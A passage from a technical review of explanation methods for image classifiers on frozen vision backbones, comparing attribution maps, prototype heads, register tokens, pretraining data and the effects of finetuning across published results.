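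There is probably a second cause. Each ImageNet photograph is a negative example for 999 classes, so a BCE probe learns that most features count against most classes. In a grid, the tiles of other classes therefore tend to receive negative attribution, which does not count toward the score. A cross-entropy probe only has to rank the correct class highest, so it can leave weak positive evidence across the grid. If so, BCE changes the rule the probe learns as well as fixing the offset.

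A simple experiment could separate the two causes. Subtracting the average class weights from a cross-entropy probe removes the offset without changing the probe's predictions. If the probe's LRP score then rose close to the BCE probe's, the offset was the cause.

### A partial replication

Oh and Noh (2025) ran the closest independent test in *Beyond Softmax*. They froze the backbone and softmax head of a trained classifier and added a second head trained with BCE. The softmax head still makes the prediction, so accuracy cannot change, while the attribution map comes from the new head.

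The table gives their ImageNet results as the share of images where the predicted class is correct and a box drawn around the map sufficiently overlaps the true box. *CAM*, the older method that Grad-CAM generalises, applies the class weights directly to each cell of the feature map.

| Method and network | Softmax head (%) | BCE head, all weights (%) | BCE head, positive weights only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
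| CAM, VGG-16 | 43.1 | 40.1 | 43.1 |
| CAM, ResNet-50 | 47.7 | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 37.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 |
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 40.3 |

BCE alone made both CAM results worse. They recovered only after Oh and Noh set the negative weights to zero. They did not try this on the softmax head, so it may account for part of the improvement. BCE also needed a correction for the imbalance between one positive class and 999 negative ones. Without that correction, Grad-CAM on VGG-16 fell to 9.3%.

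These figures suggest that the benefit of BCE depends on the attribution method and training details. They do not contradict the LRP results, because drawing a box around a whole object is a different task from picking the right tile, and the mixed Grad-CAM results agree with those of Gairola and colleagues.

Using two heads can also make the explanation less faithful, because the map explains the BCE head while the softmax head makes the decision, and the two may rely on different features. If the BCE probe also classifies the image, the map and the decision at least come from the same weights.

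*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It introduces an attribution method for ViTs that averages over slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image. On two-by-two grids, where chance is 25%, a frozen DINO with a cross-entropy probe scores 51.3%, compared with 60.2% to 65.8% for three supervised ViTs. The better attribution method therefore did not close the gap between DINO and the supervised models, and *DAVE* does not test DINO with a BCE probe.

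DeiT III, one of the supervised networks, comes from a group that adopted BCE for training on ImageNet. It has the highest score with DAVE but scores lower than the standard ViT with a version of LRP for transformers (53.8% against 58.4%). This is weak evidence because the networks differ in much more than the loss, but it does not suggest that BCE reliably produces well-localised maps.

### Comparing classes instead of changing the loss

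Since only differences between scores affect the prediction, a map can explain a difference directly. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, subtract the map of one class from that of another:

$$C_{(k,k')} = A_k - A_{k'}$$

They prove that adding any one map to every class's map leaves the prediction unchanged, and that the subtraction cancels the added map. In the two-class example, the contributions to the two classes are (2, 0) and (0, 1) before the shift, and (−4, 2) and (−6, 3) after it. Subtracting the second class's contributions from the first's gives (2, −1) both times, and these entries sum to 1, the margin by which the first class wins. The method works on an existing cross-entropy probe without retraining.

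The drawback is that the user has to choose which class to compare against. A map for "beagle rather than school bus" may highlight the whole dog, while one for "beagle rather than foxhound" may highlight only the ears. Setpal and Liu also offer a version that subtracts the average map of all classes, which is convenient but shows little about what separates similar classes. For fine-grained tasks, comparing the top two classes is probably more useful, much as DINO-QPM's table reduces the choice between two blackbirds to one feature each.

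Another option is to start from the softmax probability instead of the score. For a linear probe, its gradient with respect to the features is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial a} = p_c \Big(w_c - \sum_j p_j w_j\Big)$$

This gradient subtracts the probability-weighted average of the class weights from $w_c$, so any shared $v$ cancels again. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) reimplemented a method of this kind, made some corrections and extended it to ViTs with good results. When the classifier is almost certain of class $c$, the average nearly equals $w_c$ and the gradient almost vanishes, so the map needs rescaling.

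Contrastive maps are also harder to manipulate. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) tested networks trained to produce Grad-CAM maps that show a chosen false pattern. Among the simpler Grad-CAM variants, the one that compares a class with the mean of the other classes resisted this manipulation most consistently across four ImageNet architectures.

### B-cos probes

A linear probe may localise poorly because no single direction in the frozen features isolates a class. Gairola and colleagues therefore also tried probes with several layers. More layers normally make a head harder to explain, so they used *B-cos* layers, which replace the usual weighted sum with

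$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = |\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}\; \hat{w}^\top x$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1. With $B = 1$, this is an ordinary linear unit. A higher $B$ reduces the output for inputs that point in a different direction from the weights. An input at 60 degrees to the weights produces half the output of an equally long input aligned with them when $B = 1$, and a quarter when $B = 2$. A unit can respond strongly only if its weights align with the patterns that matter for the task.

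For a given image, the cosine factor is just a number, so each layer acts as a matrix multiplication. The whole stack then collapses into one matrix:

$$f(x) = W_L(x) \cdots W_1(x)\, x = W(x)\, x$$

The entries of $W(x)$, multiplied by the inputs, add up exactly to the class scores. Multilayer B-cos probes localised better than linear probes on the same frozen features. Conventional multilayer probes did not consistently improve localisation on ImageNet, so extra capacity alone does not explain the B-cos probes' gain.

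The exact sum covers only the probe's input features unless the backbone is also a B-cos network. With an ordinary frozen backbone, another attribution method has to trace the contributions from those features back to the pixels. The matrix also changes with every image, so users cannot inspect a fixed list of weights in advance, as they can with a linear probe. However, they get a better-localised map for each decision.

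### What the localisation scores establish

A high grid pointing score shows that the map depends on the class. A method that drew the same map for all nine classes in a three-by-three grid would average 11%, because its nine scores would add up to 100%. DINO scores 92%, so its maps don't just highlight anything that looks like an object.

The two equivalent probes make the same decisions, yet their maps score 65.7% and 11.9%, so a high score does not show that a map is faithful. Choosing the first probe for its better map is reasonable if people find that map easier to use, but this does not make the classifier rely more on the objects.

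A low score also doesn't prove that a map is wrong, because other tiles can affect the class score. In one grid from *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, two dog breeds share features that raise the class score of either. Gairola and colleagues left out maps with no positive attribution, which have no defined score, and this may have influenced their averages. BCE pushes most class scores below zero, so it could produce more such maps, and the number excluded for each loss would matter.

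Scores based on a box around the object assume even more, because they treat the object as the evidence the classifier should have used. Setpal and Liu finetuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, a dataset whose training images show water birds on water and land birds on land. Accuracy fell from 98% on such images to 41% when the backgrounds were swapped. A map confined to the bird would score well but omit the classifier's reliance on the background, just as a horse map can omit the watermark.

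The ranking of classifiers can depend on the attribution method. *CBM-Bench* (2026) used three attribution methods to rank six concept bottleneck models by how much of each concept's map fell on the right part. The average rank correlation between the methods was 0.16 on CUB, where 1 would mean full agreement and 0 none. It was 0.62 on PartImageNet and 0.10 on Pascal-Part, two other datasets with labelled object parts. Maps of different resolutions are also hard to compare. The ordinary pointing game checks whether the strongest pixel falls on the object, but a low-resolution map can have thousands of pixels tied for strongest, and it may count as a hit if any of them falls on the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found that the leading methods' scores were closer once all maps had the same resolution.

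Deletion tests don't assume that the evidence lies on the object, but *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that they create images unlike any the model was trained on. They would still be a good way to compare the maps of two equivalent probes. Both probes give the same output for every damaged image, so any difference between the deletion curves must come from the maps.

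## Which features are frozen: architecture, pretraining, layer and token

The same head can be accurate and readable on one backbone but neither on another. Backbones differ in architecture, size, pretraining images, and which outputs they pass to the head. Few studies change only one of these at a time, so readers need to check what else changed in most comparisons.

### VGG, ResNet and ViT under the same prototypes

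IDEAL's nearest-prototype rule has no trained weights, so differences in its accuracy come from the features and from how well Euclidean distance suits them. Angelov and colleagues applied it to four backbones, both frozen and finetuned. The gap in the table is how much accuracy drops when the k-means averages use frozen features instead of finetuned features.

| Backbone | Random images, frozen (%) | Averages, frozen (%) | Averages, finetuned (%) | CIFAR-10 gap (points) | CIFAR-100 gap (points) |
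|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 65.1 | 75.9 | 92.6 | 16.6 | 21.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.4 | 86.7 | 95.5 | 8.9 | 15.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 87.7 | 91.5 | 95.5 | 4.0 | 13.1 |
| ViT, base size | 93.2 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 2.9 | 11.4 |

(The accuracies are for CIFAR-10.)

Angelov and colleagues conclude that modern ViTs can remain competitive without finetuning. Their ViT's result on CIFAR-10 supports this, but the architecture may not be the reason. The VGG and ResNet weights come from the TorchVision library, whose standard versions were trained on ImageNet, while the ViT weights come from SWAG, which used far more images. The comparison includes no ResNet trained with SWAG and no ViT trained only on ImageNet, so it can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the pretraining data.

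The ResNets suggest that architecture does not fully explain the gaps. ResNet-101 is a deeper version of ResNet-50, yet its CIFAR-10 gap is less than half of ResNet-50's and only about a point wider than the ViT's. The two ResNet gaps are rough, however, because the finetuned ResNets for CIFAR-10 came already trained from another library. On CIFAR-100, where Angelov and colleagues finetuned both ResNet-101 and the ViT themselves, the gaps for these two models differ by 1.7 points.

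Almost half of VGG's gap on CIFAR-10 comes from the head. A linear probe on the same frozen features reaches 83.7%, which is 7.8 points above the averages, so the features contain considerable class information that plain distances don't capture. For the ViT, the difference is only half a point. The gaps for the ResNets can't be divided this way because their probes score six to seven points below the averages. A trained layer should at least come close to a set of averages, so those probes were probably undertrained.

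Better features also make the choice of prototypes less important. Replacing random images with averages adds 10.9 points for VGG-16 but only 2.4 for the ViT.

A smaller test on five CUB species, scored by F1, gives a different picture of the gap.

| Backbone | Finetuned network (%) | Frozen, averages (%) | Frozen, nearest real images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 83.7 | 80.0 | 72.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 83.5 | 80.1 | 72.6 |
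| ViT | 93.9 | 90.7 | 88.6 |

When the prototypes are averages, all three backbones lose between 3.3 and 3.7 points, so the ViT has no special advantage. Requiring the prototypes to be real photographs, which a user can look at, lowers accuracy by another 7 to 8 points for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 but only 2 for the ViT. Five species are too few for a firm conclusion, but better features seem to reduce the accuracy lost in making an explanation readable, even where they don't reduce the accuracy lost to freezing.

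A larger backbone usually helps. With averages as prototypes, ViT-L beats the base-size ViT on five of IDEAL's six main datasets but loses to it by 2.4 points on EuroSAT's satellite images.

### DINO and three sizes of DINOv2

*DINO-QPM* repeats its CUB experiment with four self-supervised backbones. The head is the trained adapter followed by a table that assigns five features to each species. The last column shows *patch contextualisation*, the cosine similarity between the CLS token and the average of the patch tokens, expressed as a percentage.

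| Backbone | CUB accuracy (%) | Patch contextualisation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINO, base | 37.1 | 8.9 |
| DINOv2, small, with registers | 83.4 | 42.9 |
| DINOv2, base, with registers | 88.3 | 43.9 |
| DINOv2, large, with registers | 86.5 | 2.2 |

The 51-point difference between the two base-size models has several possible causes. DINOv2 adds a training objective for patches, uses more and better-selected images, and divides each image into smaller patches. Oquab and colleagues also trained the base version of DINOv2 to imitate a network with 1.1 billion parameters. Registers explain only about five of the 51 points, since DINOv2 without them still reaches 83.3%. Frozen DINO also does poorly on CUB with a linear probe on the CLS token, so the problem is not limited to patch tokens.

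It is harder to explain why the large DINOv2 does worse than the base version. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that its patch tokens contain too little information about the whole image, and its contextualisation score of 2.2% seems to support this. But DINO scores higher and is 49 points less accurate, so the score can't be a good general predictor of accuracy. The score also detects information about the whole image only if the patch tokens store it in the same directions as the CLS token, and a trained adapter could use information stored in other directions.

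Something does change between the base and large sizes, though. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, examined how the last attention layer of DINOv2 forms the CLS token. The attention output is a weighted sum of vectors from the patches and the registers:

$$o_{\text{CLS}} = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

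They set the weights of one group to zero and compared the result with the normal output over many photographs. The patches alone reproduce the normal output almost perfectly in the small and base models, but not in the large and giant models. In the giant model, the registers alone come closer than the patches. A classifier trained on the normal output also does poorly on the patch-only output of the two larger models.

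This affects a popular kind of explanation, which colours each patch by the attention weight $a_i$ that the CLS token gives it. The resulting map describes the last layer of a base-size DINOv2 reasonably well, but it can be badly misleading for the giant model. In one example, the map looks clean, but the patch-only output has a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the normal output, so the two are essentially unrelated. Using the giant model without registers doesn't solve the problem, because its CLS token mostly keeps its value from the previous layer and the last layer's attention to the patches makes only small corrections.

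Lappe and Giese did not test DINO-QPM, but the break they found falls between the same two backbone sizes as the drop in patch contextualisation. ComFe also uses patch tokens, yet its accuracy on CUB rises from 88.3% with the base DINOv2 to 89.2% with the large one. ComFe's decoder processes all the patch tokens together, whereas DINO-QPM's adapter processes each one alone, which may be why DINO-QPM depends more on what a single token contains.

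Zimmermann and colleagues may be right that global information in the patch tokens helps accuracy, but it also makes a highlighted patch less informative about its own square of the image.

### Register tokens

Some vision transformers reuse the tokens of uninformative patches, such as clear sky in a bird photograph, to store information about the whole image. These tokens often have unusually large values and appear as bright spots in the background of attention maps. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) calls them "rogue tokens".

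*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) proposed giving the network extra tokens, called registers, to hold this information. Registers take part in attention alongside the patches but don't correspond to any part of the image, and users normally discard them at the end. Networks learn to use registers during pretraining, so someone with a frozen backbone usually has to choose a version that already has them. A later method, test-time registers, finds the few neurons that create the rogue tokens and moves their activity to an added token without retraining.

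Registers contain information about the image, even though the most extreme register in the giant DINOv2 has an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between different images. Lappe and Giese found that a few very large entries cause this high similarity. The network scales these entries down before the attention step, and the remaining entries can vary with the image.

Zimmermann and colleagues compared DINOv2 backbones with and without registers. They also built a version of their classifier that uses the CLS token instead of the patch tokens.

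| Input to the head | Registers | CUB accuracy (%) | Plausibility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch tokens | No | 83.3 | 73.5 |
| Patch tokens | Yes | 88.3 | 95.0 |
| CLS token | No | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| CLS token | Yes | 87.6 | 99.2 |

Registers add 5 points of accuracy to the patch version and 0.3 to the CLS version. We would expect this if models without registers lose accuracy because their patch tokens no longer describe their own squares of the image.

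Registers make a token's position a better guide to what the token describes. This can raise plausibility, as in the increase from 73.5% to 95.0%, without making the head's arithmetic any more faithful. Without registers, a map that highlights the sky may already be faithful, because the token at that position did add to the score. But a user would conclude that the classifier relies on the sky, even though the token may have contained information about the bird.

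Rogue tokens may not fully explain the gain. According to Lappe and Giese, researchers have found the extreme tokens only in larger vision transformers. This test used the base size, which may have a milder form of the problem. The two backbones also come from separate pretraining runs, so they could differ in other ways.

### Why the CLS version's maps look so good

The CLS version has the highest plausibility in the table, although its maps play no part in its predictions. Zimmermann and colleagues produced the maps by running the patch tokens through an adapter trained on the CLS token.

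The maps probably fall on the bird because the CLS token and the patch tokens partly share a direction in the base-size DINOv2. An adapter that responds to a cardinal in the CLS token therefore also responds to the patch tokens most like it, which are mostly on the bird. The map shows which patches resemble the CLS token, but not whether the CLS token took information from them. Lappe and Giese's results suggest that it largely did in the base model, at least in the last layer, but the same maps would have much less support in a giant model.

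With registers, there is no reason to accept this uncertainty, because the patch version is 0.7 points more accurate and its maps add up to the score. Without registers, switching to patch tokens lowers accuracy by four points.

### Pretraining images chosen to resemble the benchmarks

Most of the results for readable heads on DINOv2 are for birds and cars, two of the subjects for which Oquab and colleagues searched the web for extra pretraining images. Searches like these supplied most of DINOv2's 142 million images. For small datasets, a search had three steps:

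1. Sort the web images into 100,000 clusters by visual similarity.
2. Find the clusters that match more than three of the dataset's training images, and take 10,000 images from each.
3. Keep at most a million images per dataset.

Before the cut, this method retrieved 1.3 million web images using CUB's 5,994 training photographs and 7.2 million using the 8,144 from Stanford Cars. Oxford-IIIT Pet, Food-101, Caltech-101 and the Aircraft dataset also contributed a million images each. ImageNet had a much larger influence, since its own images and those retrieved for resembling them make up 79% of the collection.

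This is not leakage in the usual sense, because a DINOv2 classifier can't have memorised the answers to CUB's test set. DINOv2's pretraining used no labels, and near-copies of the benchmark images were removed from its data.

But it does weaken the claim that the features transfer to new tasks. The frozen features can tell 200 bird species apart, but their pretraining included a million images selected for their similarity to a bird dataset. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the features would work as well on other subjects, such as welds or seeds. Measuring how much these images matter would require a version of DINOv2 trained without them. Their effect could be small, because they are only 0.7% of the collection and ImageNet also contains many birds.

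Oquab and colleagues kept some datasets out of the search so that they could test DINOv2 on them, including the iNaturalist species collections and Places-205, a dataset of scenes. These are fairer tests, though iNaturalist still has a lot in common with ImageNet's animals and plants. Medical images differ more from ImageNet. *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) argues that DINOv2's collection probably contains few or none, since the search started from everyday photographs. ProtoFM's chest X-ray result doesn't test this kind of transfer, because it used a backbone made for X-rays.

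*Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a new encoder pretrained on 161 million images, about five sixths of which came from a similar search based on public datasets.

### DINOv2 and CLIP under the same part prototypes

Turbé and colleagues trained ProtoFM on two frozen backbones, a base-size DINOv2 and a large CLIP model.

| Backbone | CUB accuracy (%) | Prototypes used on CUB | Cars accuracy (%) |
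|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, base | 86.3 | 74 | 92.4 |
| CLIP, large | 77.4 | 57 | 93.6 |

DINOv2 leads CLIP by 8.9 points on CUB birds, even though the CLIP model is about 3.5 times as large. CLIP leads by 1.2 points on cars, which its greater size could explain. The million bird-like images can't be the only reason for DINOv2's lead on birds, because DINOv2 also had a million car-like images and still trails on cars.

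The type of token is probably part of the answer. CLIP's caption matching uses only a whole-image vector, so CLIP has no equivalent of DINOv2's patch objective, which trains patch tokens to describe their own squares of the image. ProtoFM uses only patch tokens, and to tell birds apart it has to find small differences in particular places. A linear probe on CLIP's whole-image vector does much better on CUB, reaching 84.5% in Gong and colleagues' tests, though possibly with different CLIP weights. If the two results are comparable, CLIP has the information to distinguish many of these birds, but its patch tokens don't encode it in a form that suits ProtoFM.

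This matters for named concepts because CLIP is the natural backbone for matching images with phrases but seems to be poor at showing where a bird's parts are. Turbé and colleagues don't report explanation scores for the CLIP version, so it is unknown whether its prototypes are also less consistent or less faithful.

### Layers and medical pretraining

Most studies use features from the frozen backbone's last layer, usually without testing other layers. Angelov and colleagues list this as a limitation of IDEAL. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis applied their fuzzy rules to images of the digestive tract and compared features from the last two of the 12 blocks in a small ViT. They also compared DINO pretraining on ImageNet with DINO pretraining on GastroNet-5M, a large collection of endoscopy images.

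The choice between the two blocks hardly mattered. The rules scored the same or 0.01 better with the second-to-last block on all three tasks. This is weak evidence about layers in general, because neighbouring blocks tend to have similar features and the other ten remain untested.

The pretraining images mattered more, as the results for the last block show. Each cell gives the score with GastroNet features, then with ImageNet features.

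| Head | Capsule images, normal or abnormal (AUC) | Endoscopy images, normal or abnormal (AUC) | Outlining polyps (Dice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.93 | 0.81 / 0.63 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.84 | 0.79 / 0.56 |
| Linear probe | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.84 / 0.71 |
| Support vector machine | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.84 / 0.71 |

(Dice measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, with 1 for a perfect match. A support vector machine is a trained classifier that can draw curved boundaries between classes.)

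In the middle column, the support vector machine scores 0.99 with either backbone, so the ImageNet features are enough to separate normal from abnormal images. The two methods based on similarity to stored examples still score 0.06 and 0.14 lower with the ImageNet backbone. Pretraining on relevant images evidently places similar tissue close together in feature space, which prototypes need but a flexible classifier does not. VGG-16 features showed the same weakness on CIFAR-10, where a linear probe scored well above the prototypes.

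Every head, however, does much worse at outlining polyps with ImageNet features. This task requires a decision for each patch, and the information about individual patches in these features seems to be weaker or much harder to extract.

Vasilakakis and Iakovidis also say that endoscopy pretraining allows fewer and shorter rules. Their results don't establish this, because they report 35 rules for the capsule images with GastroNet features but no count for ImageNet features.

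The same rules can help inspect computer-generated medical images. In real capsule images of polyps, 10% of patches have one particular abnormal prototype as their nearest match. In polyps made by the image generator StyleGAN, no patches do, which suggests that the generator never produces that kind of tissue. However, the nearest match depends on how the backbone represents similarity, and Vasilakakis and Iakovidis used only GastroNet features for this test. Repeating it with ImageNet features would show whether the tissue is missing from the generated images or only appears to be missing when GastroNet features are used.

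### DINOv3

DINOv3 was pretrained on about 1.7 billion images, 12 times as many as DINOv2. There is still little evidence on whether it is a better base for readable classifiers. Boneh Shitrit and colleagues used a large DINOv3 for their gazelle classifier but did not try the same prototypes on DINOv2. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) tests a frozen DINOv3 with seven billion parameters on seven X-ray datasets, but its classifier head is a network with 2.1 million weights that is not designed to be readable.

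Global information may also reappear in the patch tokens of larger models. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* cites DINOv3 as a sign that registers may not be enough to prevent this at larger scales, and that further measures could be needed during training.

In a large DINOv2 with registers, the CLS token's attention weights are a poor guide to what the token contains. This may affect the gazelle classifier, because Boneh Shitrit and colleagues look for candidate prototypes only among the 30% of patches that receive the most attention from the CLS token. If DINOv3 behaves the same way, the selection could miss useful patches. The damage would be limited, because attention only helps to choose the prototypes and does not directly affect the score.

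### Why pretraining seemed to matter less for attribution maps

Gairola and colleagues concluded that attribution maps depend much more on how the classification layer is trained than on how the backbone is pretrained. This seems to conflict with results in which accuracy ranges from 37% to 88% depending on the backbone. The contrast is greatest for DINO, which localised very well in their tests but is by far the worst backbone for DINO-QPM.

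The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The grid pointing game uses only ImageNet photographs that the classifier recognises confidently, so it does not penalise a backbone for being bad at telling sparrows apart. The heads also differ, since Gairola and colleagues' main results use linear probes, while DINO-QPM needs each patch token to be informative on its own.

Pretraining can affect the maps too. In the register test, Zimmermann and colleagues used the same kind of head and the same losses with both backbones, and plausibility still rose by 21.5 points.

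A better experiment would train probes with both losses on DINO, CLIP, and DINOv2 with and without registers, once on the CLS token and once on averaged patch tokens. Reporting accuracy and map scores for every combination would show how much the loss, backbone, and token each matter, and whether the backbones that give the best maps are also the most accurate.

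## What finetuning does to the explanations

Finetuning usually recovers some of the accuracy lost by freezing the backbone, but it also changes the features that every prototype, concept score and attribution map depends on. The most useful evidence on how this affects explanations comes from experiments that use the same backbone and head and vary only whether the backbone is finetuned.

### Clustering frozen patches into parts

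Zhu and colleagues made this comparison on CUB. Their method first finds part prototypes in frozen DINOv2 features. For each species, it drops the background and assigns the remaining $N$ patches to $K$ prototypes, usually five, by solving

$$\max_A \sum_{i,k} A_{ik} S_{ik}, \qquad \sum_k A_{ik} = \frac{1}{N}, \qquad \sum_i A_{ik} = \frac{1}{K}$$

where $S_{ik}$ is the similarity between patch $i$ and prototype $k$, and $A_{ik}$ is the share of the total assignment that goes to that pair. The first constraint gives every patch equal weight. The second gives every prototype the same number of patches, so that one prototype can't absorb the whole bird. A fast procedure called the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm finds an approximate solution by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix. Each prototype then moves slightly towards the mean of its patches, and the method continues with the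 next batch of images.

The constraints are essential. Without them, accuracy was 9.3% and consistency (the share of prototypes that mark the same body part in different birds) was 4.1%. With the constraints but without removing the background, accuracy was 64.3% and consistency was 28.4%.

To classify an image, the method takes each prototype's highest similarity to any patch. A species' score is a weighted average of these similarities for its own prototypes, so a prototype can't affect any other species' score.

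In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) criticise this method for leaving its prototypes as averages instead of replacing them with real training examples. They also note that it needs a strong pretrained backbone and many more patches per class than prototypes. When they adapted it to heart recordings, it performed poorly and failed to converge on small datasets.

### Training with and without a guiding loss

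In the second stage, Zhu and colleagues fix the prototypes and train a transformer block inserted into the backbone. Besides the classification loss, they use a loss that keeps each patch close to its assigned prototype. If $f_i$ is the patch's feature vector and $p_{k_i}$ its prototype, the loss for that patch is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(f_i^\top p_{k_i})}{\sum_{k} \exp(f_i^\top p_k)}$$

where the sum covers the prototypes of the same species. (The printed formula lacks the negative logarithm. Minimising it as printed would push patches away from their prototypes, the opposite of what the text describes.)

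| Version | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) | Distinctiveness (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features | 63.74 | 83.37 | 96.07 | 77.96 |
| Trained without the guiding loss | 55.61 | 77.67 | 80.41 | 90.78 |
| Trained with the guiding loss | 66.40 | 82.97 | 96.74 | 91.02 |

Training on class labels alone raised accuracy by 12.8 points but made the prototypes worse on all three measures. Distinctiveness fell most, so the prototypes of a species overlapped more. Adding the guiding loss reversed this decline without lowering accuracy, but the prototypes were not clearly better than those of the frozen version. The full model's distinctiveness is 94.45% in Zhu and colleagues' main comparison and 96.74% here, a larger difference than the one between the frozen and guided versions.

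Freezing the features also accounts for only part of the 13-point accuracy gap. A linear probe on frozen DINOv2 features reaches 89.6%, so a more flexible head can close most of the gap without changing the features.

Training also weakens the link between a prototype and its picture. Each prototype is an average of features from the frozen backbone, but the classifier compares it with features from the trained network, so the patches closest to a prototype may not be the ones that formed it. The guiding loss limits this drift, though none of the three scores measures it directly.

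Zhu and colleagues trained older prototype networks on the same DINOv2 backbone, also by inserting blocks. With five prototypes per species, the results were:

| Network | Consistency (%) | Distinctiveness (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1.30 | 11.99 | 88.16 |
| ProtoPool | 29.27 | 89.62 | 89.90 |
| TesNet | 58.60 | 81.93 | 90.35 |
| Huang and colleagues | 67.80 | 72.12 | 90.06 |
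| Zhu and colleagues | 66.40 | 94.45 | 90.82 |

Accuracy varies by less than three points, while consistency ranges from about 1% to 68%. All five networks had trained features, so training doesn't by itself determine how consistent the prototypes are. The losses used in training matter much more. For example, TesNet and the network by Huang and colleagues use losses that push the prototypes of a species apart, which ProtoPNet does not.

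### PIP-Net and ProtoQuant with both kinds of backbone

Turbé and colleagues tested ProtoFM only on frozen backbones. Pardyl and colleagues tested two other heads, PIP-Net and ProtoQuant, on both a frozen and a finetuned base-size DINOv2.

Pardyl and colleagues also confirm that ProtoQuant's original procedure finetunes the backbone on the target dataset before freezing it, although Janusz and colleagues present ProtoQuant as a head that needs no backbone tuning. When Pardyl and colleagues followed the original procedure with a small DeiT backbone, they got 87.0% accuracy on cropped CUB images, almost exactly the published 86.9%.

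The table gives results after training on class labels. Accuracy is measured with a linear probe on each method's output. *Purity* measures how consistently the patches assigned to one prototype show the same annotated part. *Retrieval* is the share of searches in which the closest match to a part, such as a wheel, is the same part in another image. PartImageNet is a set of ImageNet photographs with object parts outlined.

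| Head | Backbone | PartImageNet accuracy (%) | PartImageNet purity (%) | PartImageNet retrieval (%) | CUB accuracy (%) | CUB purity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | Frozen | 87.2 | 37.1 | 51.5 | 88.8 | 39.4 |
| PIP-Net | Finetuned | 88.2 | 22.1 | 29.1 | 90.0 | 37.2 |
| ProtoQuant | Frozen | 87.8 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 84.9 | 41.0 |
| ProtoQuant | Finetuned | 88.1 | 62.8 | 35.2 | 89.4 | 21.2 |

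On PartImageNet, finetuning adds at most one point of accuracy and lowers retrieval by more than 20 points. On birds, it raises ProtoQuant's accuracy by 4.5 points but halves its purity, while PIP-Net loses only two points of purity. PIP-Net's parts also predict the locations of the annotated body parts better after finetuning, with the error falling from 10.2 to 8.4. Pardyl and colleagues suggest that parts can score well on this measure if they lie on the bird, even if they mix several body parts.

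Finetuning lowered PIP-Net's accuracy on dog breeds from 86.8% to 86.0% and both heads' accuracy on flowers by 0.1 points, although they also write that it raises accuracy on every dataset. The losses were much larger in PIP-Net's first stage, which trains without class labels. Finetuning the backbone at that stage lowered the PartImageNet probe score from 77.8% to 57.6% and purity from 50.7% to 26.4%. Without labels, this training evidently discarded much of what DINOv2 had learned.

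Low purity makes a prototype harder to name, but no less faithful as an explanation. A finetuned prototype may respond to both the beak and the wing because the combination identifies a species. The scoring sheet would still add up correctly, even if the user could no longer tell what the prototype stands for.

### Attribution maps and human gaze

Eye-tracking data give less support to freezing. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (*Bridging Human and Model Attention*, 2026) trained a ViT on three tasks with frozen and finetuned backbones, then compared its relevance maps with where people had looked. Each table cell lists the finetuned result first.

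| Task | Accuracy (%) | Overlap with gaze | Correlation with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 87.59 / 83.71 | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.57 |
| Facial expressions | 97.85 / 70.17 | 0.54 / 0.44 | 0.46 / 0.28 |
| Chest X-rays | 81.31 / 73.83 | 0.48 / 0.65 | 0.16 / −0.04 |

For birds and faces, finetuning brings the maps closer to human gaze on both measures. The difference is small for birds and large for facial expressions, where the frozen backbone also classifies poorly.

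Stefani and colleagues conclude from the higher overlap on X-rays that freezing improves interpretability in medical imaging, but the correlation doesn't support this. A map spread fairly evenly over the lungs would overlap well with a broad pattern of gaze yet have a correlation near zero, because it wouldn't single out the places where radiologists looked longest. The frozen maps fit that description. The accuracies are also consistent with a test set of only 107 X-rays, where the gap between the two versions is eight images.

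Comparing explanations with human gaze tests whether they are plausible, not whether they are faithful to the classifier. To test whether a classifier relies on an irrelevant feature, researchers need a confounder they control.

### Coloured squares in the training images

Angelov and colleagues ran such a test with IDEAL, using a design by Bontempelli and colleagues. They used images of five CUB species and, for three of those species, training images that contained a coloured square. Every training image of a crested auklet, for example, had a blue one. The test images had no squares, so a classifier that had learned to rely on them would fail.

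The experiment compared each frozen backbone with a copy finetuned for 15 passes over the marked images. The scores are F1 averages over five runs.

| Prototypes | Backbone | Squares, frozen (%) | Squares, finetuned (%) | Clean, frozen (%) | Clean, finetuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means averages | VGG-16 | 78.52 | 73.19 | 80.01 | 81.98 |
| K-means averages | ResNet-50 | 76.68 | 67.16 | 80.10 | 79.38 |
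| K-means averages | ViT | 80.70 | 66.58 | 90.67 | 92.85 |
| Real images | VGG-16 | 64.13 | 71.00 | 72.11 | 78.90 |
| Real images | ResNet-50 | 67.68 | 69.03 | 72.64 | 80.05 |
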